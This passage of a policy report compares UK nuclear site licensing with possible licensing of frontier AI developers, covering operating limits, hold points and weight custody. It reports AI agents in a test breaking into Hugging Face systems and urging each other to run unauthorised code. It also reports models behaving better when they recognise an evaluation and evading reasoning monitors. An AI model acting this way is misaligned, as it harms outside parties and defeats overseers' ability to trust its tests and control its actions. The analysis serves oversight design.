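On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, *Los Angeles Times*, 2026). If OpenAI had held a nuclear-style licence, the state could also have asked whether the company had broken a written limit, which is easier to prove than what it should have foreseen. A breach would not necessarily have led to a prosecution. When a nuclear licensee breaks an operating rule, ONR considers the hazard, how far the licensee lost control and how much it was to blame.

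### Five candidate limits

The steps in the reactor example work fairly well for a limit on network access. The hazard is that agents under test could break into other people's computers, so the safety limit might be that nothing they send reaches the internet. The margin is harder to set, because an agent either has a route to the internet or does not.

ONR faces a similar problem with plutonium. In one of its examples, analysis shows that a glovebox can safely hold four canisters but cannot show that five would be safe, so the safety limit is four. Safety measures must prevent more than two from being there, and only one is allowed in normal operation. An AI developer could likewise put two independent barriers between its agents and the internet, and treat the failure of either as a breach. The everyday rule might be that test machines may connect only to listed services that have no internet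 route of their own. That rule would have excluded the shared service at OpenAI, which had such a route.

The table applies the same approach to four other limits. The rules and numbers are illustrative.

| Limit | Possible rule | What is measured | Evidence that it affects harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Only 20 named employees may run the model without its usual safeguards | Permissions and log-ins | In OpenAI's later tests, models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software |
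| Tools and networks | Test machines may connect only to listed services with no route to the internet | Network traffic | Agents reached Hugging Face through a service that had such a route |
| Agents running together | No more than 100 agents may share a service | Number of agents using each service | Agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone |
| Monitoring | No agent may use tools unless a working monitor reads its activity | Runs covered, and the share of planted violations that the monitor catches | No monitor read the reasoning of the agents in the July tests |
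| Shutdown time | Staff must be able to stop every agent within ten minutes of a serious alert | Time taken in unannounced drills | Hundreds of agents copied one agent's discovery within hours |

An inspector could check compliance with all five limits fairly easily. The limits would also meet ONR's expectation that a rule be simple, measurable and clear about what counts as a breach. The evidence that each limit matters is much stronger than the evidence for where to set it.

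The limit on agents running together is the clearest example. The evidence from July suggests that large groups can be more dangerous than single agents, but nobody has shown that 100 agents are safe and 1,000 are not. Even 100 might be too many, since more than 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so a cap on the total would have slowed the company down a great deal. If the cap had instead applied to the number of agents sharing a service, OpenAI could have kept running just as many by giving each group its own copy.

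A monitoring rule should not be based on average coverage, because a company could monitor 95% of its agents' activity and leave out the most dangerous 5%. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored a "significant majority" of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which it had deliberately reduced the safeguards. It now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning with tools to train a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, or tests such a model with tools. This rule is much closer to condition 27. As with the feed pumps, a developer whose monitor broke down could let the work continue briefly, with fewer agents and no network access.

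The reactor formula also helps with shutdown time. The margin a developer needs depends on how quickly its agents can cause harm and how long it takes to stop them. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding worrying activity. For serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of being paged. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the agents could carry on for an hour. At their average rate, the agents in the July incident would have exchanged over 500 messages in that time. When one of those agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another gave it the go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

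The comparison is weak because engineers can calculate how fast coolant heats up in a given fault, but nobody can yet calculate how fast a new model's agents might do damage. If each generation works faster, a shutdown time that was safe for one generation may be too long for the next. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe problems, which would remove most of the human delay but probably interrupt more harmless work.

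### Evidence from models that may recognise a test

A developer that wants to loosen a limit will usually test how its models behave without that limit. The biggest difference from a reactor is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, whereas fuel heats up the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. A developer might reasonably want to give the newer model more freedom because of this large improvement. But six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting,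 and told readers to weigh the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is in a test.

AI models' awareness of being evaluated seems to be growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The models may be better behaved, but they could also have produced this result by being better at spotting simulations.

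The signs that a model is aware of being tested may be incomplete. OpenAI used another model to look for them in what GPT-6 Astra wrote while reasoning. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra writes much less than GPT-5.6 Sol to solve the same problems, so it might recognise a test without writing that down. This is plausible but hard to check, because the written reasoning wouldn't show it.

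There is some direct evidence that a model can behave differently when it believes it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. But a developer that had measured 7% and doubled it to be cautious would have planned for 14%, less than half the rate without the sentence.

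The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises tests. Suppose it recognises a fraction a of them, always behaves well in those, and otherwise misbehaves at the same rate u as in real use. The measured rate will then be

m = (1 − a) × u.

If a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be lower than its real rate. When the measured rate is 1% and the model recognises half of the tests, the real rate is 2%. If it recognises 90% of them, the real rate is 10%. Reactor engineers can allow for a faulty thermometer because they can check it against one they know to be accurate. An AI developer has no equally reliable way to measure what share of the tests a model recognises, so it doesn't know how much safety margin to add.

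When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to do software tasks, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model they had evaluated with the same set-up. A rule that allowed a model more tools as long as it scored below a certain level could therefore allow or deny the same model those tools, depending on how the evaluator counted its cheating.

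The safest limits for now are those that would still work if the model were trying to get around them. A regulator can check that a test machine has no route to the internet, or that staff can cut the power to it, without relying on the model's behaviour in tests. It should be more sceptical of a developer who wants to remove one of those barriers because a new model scored 0% for misbehaviour.

Experience from real use could be better evidence than tests, since a model doing real work has less reason to think it is being tested. A developer might start a new model with a few agents and tight network restrictions, then loosen the limits as the model completed more monitored work without a serious breach. If the developer saw no serious breach in 10,000 independent tasks, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 3 in 10,000. But at 100,000 tasks a day, that could still mean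 up to about 30 serious breaches a day, so the developer would need far more experience, or other safeguards, before it allowed that many tasks.

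## Hold points in training and deployment

When a developer loosens a model's limits in steps, someone must decide when each step may begin. In a nuclear project, the licensee proposes the steps and ONR chooses which ones need its permission. AI developers also work in stages, but they decide for themselves when to begin most of them. The US government's reviews come shortly before public release.

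### Construction, commissioning and restart

Licence condition 19 covers the construction of new plant. Condition 21 covers commissioning, when the licensee first runs the plant and checks that it works as designed. Work under both conditions proceeds in stages, as do modifications under condition 22, and ONR can require the licensee to get its consent before starting any stage. ONR can also order a halt to construction at any point.

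Condition 21 separates testing a plant from using it. The licensee may run the plant only for commissioning until it has finished the relevant tests and considered the results. It must also consider a safety case that covers every change since construction began. Under ONR's *LC21*, an inspection guide from April 2026, the tests should become steadily more demanding. A plant might run first with no radioactive material, then with a trace of it, and finally with the full amount. The licensee must test its emergency arrangements before the radioactive stage begins.

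Condition 30 requires periodic shutdowns for maintenance that staff cannot do while the plant is running, and condition 31 lets ONR order a shutdown. The operator needs ONR's consent to restart after an ordered shutdown, but after a periodic shutdown it needs consent only if ONR has said so.

ONR has required consent for routine restarts at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, since 1996. The reactor shuts down every 18 months for refuelling and inspection. ONR's *Consent to Start up the Sizewell B Reactor* (2026) describes the shutdown that began on 22 May 2026. EDF had discussed its plans with ONR the previous November, and ONR used specialist inspectors from six fields during the shutdown.

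Some issues were still unresolved when ONR's inspector recommended consent in July. An alarm had suggested a loose part in one of the steam generators, but EDF searched and found no part, damage or clear cause. ONR accepted EDF's argument that the reactor could still run within its existing safety case, with extra guidance for operators during the restart. Four routine leak tests were also unfinished, and EDF undertook to complete them before or during the return to service.

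According to *LC30*, ONR's inspection guide to the condition, ONR consents to a restart only when it is satisfied that the plant can run safely until its next periodic shutdown. The licensee will have to make its case again at that shutdown.

### Hinkley Point C, stage by stage

Hinkley Point C is a two-reactor power station under construction in Somerset. ONR licensed the site in November 2012, but the licensee, the EDF company NNB GenCo, still needed permission for each of the stages below. When ONR (2017) announced the first consent, it said that the consent did not cover all of the construction.

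| Date | Next stage | Form of permission | What ONR looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | First structural concrete, for the technical galleries | Consent | An adequate safety case and a company prepared for the work |
| July 2018 | Pumping station for cooling water | Agreement under the company's own arrangements | An extra check in the long gap before the next consent |
| November 2018 | Base slab under the first reactor building | Consent | A stable design, a capable organisation and control of suppliers |
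| January 2022 | Bulk installation of pipes, cables and ventilation | Permission under the company's own arrangements | Readiness for up to 4,000 workers doing many jobs at once |
| November 2022 | Departure of the first reactor vessel from its French factory | Flexible permission | Evidence that the vessel was sound |
| November 2024 | Installation of the first reactor vessel | Consent | Answers to earlier doubts about the vessel, and a site ready for the lift |
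| June 2026 | Installation of the second reactor vessel | Flexible permission | One inspection of readiness |

The base slab shows why ONR may intervene long before there is any radiation. The slab is typically 4 metres thick under the reactor building, and once the concrete sets, it limits what engineers can put on top. ONR (2018) therefore asked whether the design was settled enough to pour the slab. Its assessors thought the remaining risk of ruling out better options was small and well managed.

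That decision was also quick, because ONR had followed the work throughout. ONR had a first draft of its assessment by 10 October 2018. The company's board released the hold point on 2 November, after its nuclear safety committee and an internal panel had considered the evidence. ONR accepted the final version of the assessment five days later.

ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025) gives two reasons for requiring formal consent before the first reactor vessel was lifted into place. ONR wanted quality problems at the French factory and irregularities in a Japanese supplier's manufacturing records dealt with first, and it wanted to publish its reasons for trusting such an important component. ONR probably would not have required consent for the lift alone because, although the vessel weighs almost 500 tonnes, the main dangers were to the workers, the vessel and nearby equipment.

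When the vessel left the factory, the company had listed 20 points to settle later. Six were still open when ONR consented to the installation. ONR accepted this because the remaining work did not affect the decision to install the vessel, and the company would finish it before the plant's hot functional tests. A hold point can therefore work while some questions are still open, provided the regulator can tell which ones can wait.

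The second vessel went through approval much faster. ONR's *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation* (2026) attributes this to the regulator's confidence in how the company had handled the first. Commissioning will bring further stages. ONR inspected the company's preparations for commissioning in May 2026 and rated them Green, according to its *Hinkley Point C* (2026).

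### Five hold points for an AI model

A regulator could place hold points at five moments in the life of a frontier model. The sequence below is illustrative.

| Hold point | Evidence available | Harm that could already have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Plans, security arrangements, forecasts and tests of earlier models | None from the new model |
| At checkpoints during the run | Tests of the unfinished model | Theft of the weights, or a break-out if the model trains with tools |
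| Before internal deployment | Tests of the finished or nearly finished model | A break-out during testing |
| Before public release | Records of the model doing real work inside the company | Sabotage of the company's systems, attacks on outsiders, or hidden flaws in models it helped to build |
| Before a major widening of access | Monitoring of the first customers | Misuse by those customers |

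Evidence about a model is weakest before training, but the developer still has most of its options. Some choices are hard to reverse, as with a reactor's base slab. For example, it is probably easier to exclude detailed instructions for making viruses from the training data than to remove the knowledge from the trained model. A regulator could also require the developer to have security good enough to protect the finished weights before the run begins, since weights can be stolen during training.

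At checkpoints, the regulator should usually let training continue while the developer tests a saved copy of the model, and the developer should stop the run only if the results are bad. Pausing a run on 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each would waste $4.8 million a day. Capabilities tend to rise with each multiplication of computing power, so it makes sense to test after each doubling. In a 100-day run at constant speed, that might mean tests on days 10, 20, 40 and 80.

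A complete halt would be easier to justify when the type of danger changes. One example is the start of reinforcement learning with software tools, because the model can then act on other computers. OpenAI's own proposal for safety documents before such training continues would fit this hold point.

Condition 21 suggests a way to define internal deployment. A developer could run a new model for testing, but could not give it real work until the developer had considered the test results and the regulator had consented. The developer would have to define "real work" precisely, for example as any task that gives the model access to the developer's own code. Otherwise staff might gradually start using a model for real work while it was officially still being tested.

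Testing needs stages too, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation. A developer could first test a model without tools, then with tools on a few isolated machines, and then with many agents at once. Before the second stage, the developer would have to show that it could shut everything down.

By the time of public release, the regulator has much more evidence, but refusal does the developer the most harm. The company has paid for the training, its customers are waiting, and its staff may already depend on the model. This is another reason for the regulator to raise serious doubts at an earlier hold point.

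A limited release gives useful evidence about common faults but much less about rare, malicious users. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to use the model to build a weapon. There is about a 1% chance that a group of 1,000 early customers would include even one such person, while 100 million users would include about 1,000. Early customers are also likely to be better vetted than the general public, so a trial without incidents would be even weaker evidence about malicious users. The regulator should therefore ask for tests of the safeguards as well as a clean record. Publishing the weights should always require the regulator's consent.

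The nuclear rules on shutdown need more adaptation. Engineers have to stop a reactor to inspect some of its parts, but a developer can examine a copy of a model while the original keeps running, so routine shutdowns would add little. Condition 30's requirement that the licensee regularly justify continued operation is more useful. An AI regulator could let permission to run a model lapse after, say, a year unless the developer produced an updated safety case.

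Condition 31, which lets the regulator order a licensee to stop an operation, applies more directly to AI developers. If a regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop its cybersecurity tests in early July, the company would have had to show that restarting them was safe, instead of simply resuming them two days later. But the regulator could have given that order only if it had known about the problem, so this power depends on prompt incident reports.

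### From prior notice to prior approval

A government could introduce these hold points in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how it could work up to requiring approval for training runs. At first, developers would only have to notify the government before a large run. Later, they would have to submit a risk assessment, possibly a safety case, covering the model's expected capabilities, the security of its weights and the plans for testing. Outside experts could review the assessment.

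The last step would be to require approval before a training run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. If the developer could not show that the risks were low enough, it could not start the run. Belfield also proposes a separate decision at release, when a regulator could require further tests, stronger safeguards or more training.

To catch secret training runs, auditors could receive reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. They might also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip busy with an undeclared run would respond late. Governments could bar companies that broke the rules from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips.

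The gradual approach has the advantage that officials would read many risk assessments before they had to refuse one. But President Trump revoked the US federal duty to report large training runs in January 2025, along with the executive order by President Biden that had created it. A new law would have to begin by restoring that duty.

Belfield also assumes that computing power will continue to drive progress, and that each company will do only one or two frontier training runs a year. He accepts that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made large data centres less important. Post-training already complicates the plan, because a developer can produce several noticeably stronger models from one pretraining run. A regulator that approved only the pretraining run would miss some of the steps that made those models dangerous.

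### What the federal government does now

Officially, the US government does not approve frontier models. The voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. National security agencies could get early access to the models that are best at cyberattacks, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

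The White House finalised the framework in August without disclosing how it would measure models or when the reviews would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). ONR, by contrast, publishes its reasons when it consents to a stage at Hinkley Point C.

A developer that gives the government its 30 days does not formally need permission to release the model afterwards, but the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 suggests that officials may expect developers to follow their instructions.

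A Senate bill would give federal reviewers access to a model 45 days before its release. Access alone would not create a hold point, because if the reviewers could only report what they found, the developer could still release the model after the 45 days.

In September 2026, senators discussed giving the government a stronger power to block unsafe models. According to Stan, relaying a Reuters report, the negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would have let companies challenge a decision in federal court. They had not settled how much power the government should have, and they disagreed about who should run the tests.

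Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Schiff has since proposed a true hold point at release in his MONITOR bill.

### How long a 45-day review would delay a release

OpenAI's releases in early 2026 show how much the timing of a review matters. The company released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and GPT-5.4 on 5 March. The table assumes that each model was ready only on the day it came out.

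| | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Days between releases | 56 | 28 |
| Share taken by a 45-day review of the finished model | 80% | 161% |
| Share taken if 30 of the 45 days overlap with training | 27% | 54% |

If the review could begin only when a model was finished, GPT-5.3-Codex would have come out on 22 March and GPT-5.4 on 19 April. The releases would still have been 28 days apart, as long as the government could review both models at once. With only one team of reviewers, the second review would have started on 22 March and GPT-5.4 would have come out on 6 May, 62 days late.

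These figures probably overstate the delay, because developers normally spend some time testing a finished model, and government reviewers could work alongside them. The reviewers could also start on checkpoints before training ends, much as ONR drafted its assessment of the Hinkley Point C base slab before the company's board had decided to proceed. If 30 days of the review had overlapped with training, each model would have been 15 days late.

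An early review has its own weakness, because post-training can change a model a great deal. Reviewers could examine the developer's security, monitoring and emergency plans while training continued, but they would have to repeat the most important capability and behaviour tests on the final version. If that version were much stronger than the checkpoint they had tested, 15 days might not be enough, and the law should let them ask for more time.

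### Models that never reach the public

A hold point at release does not apply to a model that its developer never releases. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Axios also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

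If a law covered only release, a company that kept a model internal would never have to apply for permission. It could write its code and develop its next model using one it considered too dangerous for customers. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The report is based largely on what employees said, and outsiders cannot check how dangerous the models are. It also contains some evidence for a hold point at release, since both companies were apparently keeping powerful models from the public. Withholding a model protects people from customers who would misuse it, but not from theft, an agent that escapes, or a model that secretly sabotages its successor.

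The value of a rule that requires review only at release depends on when the harm is likely to occur. If 40% of the risk from a new model arose before release, even a perfect review at release could remove only the other 60%. That share will shrink if companies keep their most capable models in-house for longer.

Existing rules cover internal use only lightly. California receives only summaries of developers' own risk assessments, and the federal arrangement centers on previews before release. Of the hold points above, the one before internal deployment would fill the largest gap, because officials could test a real model before the company puts thousands of copies to work internally.

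Developers would object that this puts a regulator in the middle of their research, since they try out many models and discard most of them. The rule could reasonably be limited to models that are more capable than any the company already uses, or that have new access to important systems, so that small experimental models would not need consent.

### Whether delay helps less careful rivals

A careful developer that waits alone may lose customers, and a careless rival may reach dangerous capabilities first. This is a strong objection to voluntary pauses such as Anthropic's in November.

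Under a licensing law, careless companies would usually wait longest because they would have the weakest evidence and the most problems to fix. A regulator could also reward a good record, as ONR did when it approved the second reactor vessel at Hinkley Point C more quickly than the first. Careful work might then help a company reach the market sooner.

Foreign rivals are harder to deal with. A review at release costs a developer some sales, but the developer can keep working on its next model during the review. If it has a six-month lead over a foreign competitor, a 45-day review shortens its lead in released products to four and a half months. Reviews of later models do not shorten the lead further if they take the same amount of time.

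A hold point before internal deployment could delay a developer more, because developers use each model to help build the next. Suppose a generation normally takes six months and each review adds 45 days before the company can use the new model. After four generations, the company would be about six months behind schedule, which is its entire lead. If most of each review overlapped with training and added only ten days, the company would be 40 days behind. The regulator therefore has a strong reason to do as much of the review as possible before the model is finished.

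A delay at a hold point does not always help a developer's rivals. Competitors learn from released models and sometimes train on their answers, so a later release also slows some of those competitors. And if the hold point before training forces a developer to improve its security, a foreign government may no longer be able to steal the weights, which is its cheapest way to catch up.

Belfield would go further and let countries import the most advanced chips only if they regulated frontier AI to an agreed standard. That might keep careless foreign developers from benefiting, but he expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. Until then, a government with a close foreign rival would have to give up some of its lead to check its own companies' models. That loss would be easier to justify for a model that might escape or help someone build a weapon than for a routine upgrade.

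## Licensing a product that can be copied and has no fixed site

A regulator can enforce a hold point only if it knows who is doing the work and where. ONR has little trouble with this, because a reactor and most of its hazard stay where the licensee built it. A frontier model is a set of files. Its developer may train it in one country and run it in several others, and anyone who copies the files has the whole model.

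### The conditions that depend on a place

Every nuclear site licence covers one named site. The map in ONR's guide for applicants shows three licensees at Hinkley Point, one for each generation of power station, and the boundaries between their sites determine which licensee is responsible for each building. Five of the licence's 36 conditions depend heavily on having a site. The AI equivalents below are illustrative.

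| Condition | What the nuclear licensee must do | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Keep unauthorised people out and mark the boundary | Control who can log in to the systems that hold the weights |
| 3 | Stay in overall control of the site, and get ONR's consent before transferring it | Keep control of rented machines through contracts and encryption keys |
| 4 | Bring in and store nuclear matter only under adequate arrangements | Control dangerous training data and models obtained from other companies |
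| 5 | Get consent before sending most nuclear matter anywhere in the UK except another recognised nuclear site, and record each consignment | Send weights only to approved hosts, and record each copy |
| 16 | Give ONR a plan of every building that might affect safety, and update it at once | Keep a current list of every company and data centre that holds the weights |

According to ONR's inspection guide to condition 2, a marked boundary has two uses. The licensee can apply different entry rules to workers and the public, and people can see whether they are on the site, so they know what to do in an emergency. An AI developer can control entry with a login system, but nothing can mark out the people an emergency would affect, because an escaped model could attack someone on another continent who has never heard of its developer.

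Condition 5 adapts better than the others, but it is written for consignments that leave one place and arrive at another. A developer that sends weights to a cloud company still has them, so it would have to keep records of a growing number of copies. A nuclear licensee must keep its records for 30 years, or 50 if the consignment is lost or stolen.

### Responsibility that outlasts the licence

A nuclear licensee's duties can outlast its licence. Under the 1965 Act, they continue through a "period of responsibility", which normally ends when ONR gives written notice that the danger has passed or grants a new licence for the site. Until then, ONR can order a former licensee to prevent any remaining risk or to warn people about it.

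The licensee is also strictly liable for nuclear damage. Victims claim against the licensee even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, so they don't have to work out which company was to blame. Parliament caps the total and requires the licensee to hold insurance or other funds to cover it. For a large reactor, the cap has been rising in yearly steps towards €1.2 billion. The liability can also continue after nuclear matter leaves the site. Under section 7 of the Act, it generally covers stolen material until it reaches another licensed site or a country outside the liability treaties.

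An AI law could borrow both ideas. A developer that lost its licence would remain responsible for its models. Victims of an escaped model could claim against the developer without first finding out whether the developer, the cloud company or a customer was at fault.

Deciding when the responsibility should end would be harder. If every copy was on servers the developer controlled, the developer could delete them and show the regulator its records. Once someone had stolen or published the weights, nobody could confirm that the last copy was gone, and the regulator would have to judge whether the model was still dangerous. A model that finds software flaws might stop being dangerous within a few years, if companies had fixed those flaws by then. A model that helps people make biological viruses could stay dangerous for much longer.

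### What an AI licence could attach to

The table compares five things an AI licence could cover. The comparison is this report's own, since no published scheme seems to compare them in this way.

| Licence attaches to | Rented computers in several countries | Model sold through another firm's cloud | Change of owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Covers them all, but inspectors may have no right to enter a foreign data centre | Covers the developer, which must bind the cloud firm by contract | A sale of shares leaves the same licensee; a buyer of the model needs its own licence |
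| The data centre | Needs a licence in each country, even for a single training run | Covers the cloud firm, which may know little about the model | The model can simply move to another building |
| Computing power | Someone must add up use across all the providers | Measures how much the model runs, but not what it does | Ownership makes no difference to the amount used |
| The training run | Works if the developer declares the whole run | Does not cover what happens after training | The buyer gets a finished model and no further duties |
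| The weights | Covers every authorised copy, wherever it is | Covers the cloud firm's copy too | The buyer needs approval before taking a copy |

The company is the best of these to license, because somebody has to answer for the safety case and the incident reports. Those who favour regulating developers as entities reach the same conclusion. But a company licence needs some of the control over location and access that a nuclear licence gets from being tied to a site. The developer could keep a register of every place that holds the weights of its most dangerous models, and get the regulator's consent before adding a new one. Amazon and Google both sell access to Anthropic's Claude models, for example, and each would need to be an approved host. The developer's contracts with hosts would have to give inspectors access, and the regulator could refuse a host in a country that would not allow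 inspections.

Changes of ownership also need more care than in the nuclear industry, where a buyer cannot take the reactor away. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid to use its models without buying the company. If Inflection had held a company licence, it would have kept it after losing most of the people who made it fit to hold one. A version of condition 36 would have covered the loss of staff, and a version of condition 5 the transfer of the models.

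### Stolen weights

A licensee that stores plutonium can detect a theft by measuring its stock. An AI developer may never find out that its model's weights were stolen, because copying them leaves the originals in place. The developer's licence therefore mainly has to prevent theft, through rules on security, staff vetting and the number of copies.

If the developer discovers the theft, it can still meet its duties to report incidents and carry out emergency plans. Officials can also use the safety case, which records what the model can do, to decide whom to warn. But the developer's duties on modifications, operating limits and monitoring don't restrict what happens to the stolen copy, because the thief can retrain it, connect it to any tool and run as many copies as his computers allow.

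Under nuclear-style liability, the developer would still be liable after the theft, which would give it a reason to invest in security. As with liability generally, that incentive would be limited by how much the developer could pay.

### Published weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights deliberately gives up the same controls. The safeguards inside the model may also fail. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyberattack skills of such "open-weight" models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused the hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

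The hold point before publication is therefore the last one that matters. The safety case would have to cover every later use of the model and assume that users will remove the safeguards and add better tools. Developers can choose to wait at this point. The Chinese company Z.ai sold access to its GLM-5.3 model before publishing the weights, and it delayed publication to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly do not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

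Refusing consent can deprive people of useful open models. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on their phones without a signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language. These projects are far from the frontier, though, and a licence for the most capable models need not affect them.

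A nuclear-style period of responsibility would be especially harsh on developers of open models, who would be liable for what others did with models they could no longer control. Few companies would publish a frontier model on those terms. A legislature that wanted some open releases could end the developer's liability once the regulator had consented, but victims might then have nobody to claim against.

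### Models that other companies build

A licence binds only its holder. If a second company independently builds an equally capable model, the first company's duties don't cover that model, and the second company needs its own licence only if it is within the country's jurisdiction. A government can usually find an unlicensed reactor because a reactor needs fuel, a large building and cooling water. Training a model that matches last year's best takes much less, so an unlicensed developer is harder to find.

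Some companies that appear to reproduce a model's abilities independently rely on distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of a better one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. A licence could require developers to check who their largest customers are and look for accounts that collect answers to train other models. These checks would slow companies that rely on distillation, but would not stop a company with enough chips and good researchers from building a similar model itself.

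Open models are currently a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December, the leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

The gap in cyberattack skills seems to be larger. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry got a similar result in October with the newer GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the shorter estimates may be too low.

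These gaps affect what a regulator can achieve by refusing consent. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost four weeks and scored higher. An American regulator that blocked Ergo would probably have kept very little general ability from anyone. Refusal could still have been justified if Ergo was unusually good at something dangerous that a general index barely measures, such as biology. A regulator should therefore compare an open model with what people can already download, one dangerous ability at a time.

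### How a computing threshold ages

Most proposed laws use the amount of computing in a training run to decide which developers to cover. But better algorithms and data keep reducing the computing that a given capability needs. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes N operations today will take

N / g^t

operations after t years. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations, California's threshold, costs $100 million in computing today. Chips also improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, so the cost falls faster than the number of operations.

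| Yearly fall in the computing needed | To match today's model after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 operations, $22 million | 1.1 × 10^25 operations, $5 million |
| 10-fold | 10^25 operations, $6.7 million | 10^24 operations, $450,000 |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10^24 operations, $3.4 million | 2.5 × 10^23 operations, $110,000 |

The slowest rate is close to the three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The middle rate is the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The fastest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) and applies to companies catching up with a level others have already reached. Even at the slowest rate, a follower could match today's model a year later using a third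 of the computing power, and would no longer need a licence.

A model trained with less computing than the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has already outscored one trained with more. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twice the threshold in 2023 and that DeepSeek-V3.2 took less than half the threshold in 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146 on Epoch's capability index, against GPT-4's 126. A rougher estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 operations. Less than seven months after Grok 4 came out, the open model Kimi K2.5 got about the same score with roughly an eightieth of the computing.

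None of the yearly rates is reliable. Published estimates for the early stage of training alone range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and most leave out much of the progress in post-training. Some of the measured gains probably come from distillation, which can take very little compute. One early distilled model kept 97% of the larger model's ability using 3% of its computing budget. If followers depend on distillation, a licence that made distillation harder would also slow the fall in their costs.

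A fixed computing threshold also becomes too broad over time. The computing used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so ordinary models keep crossing a threshold that once covered only the leading ones. If the computing needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a regulator would have to lower the threshold tenfold each year to keep covering that capability, but raise it fivefold to keep covering only the few largest developers. After one year, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 50.

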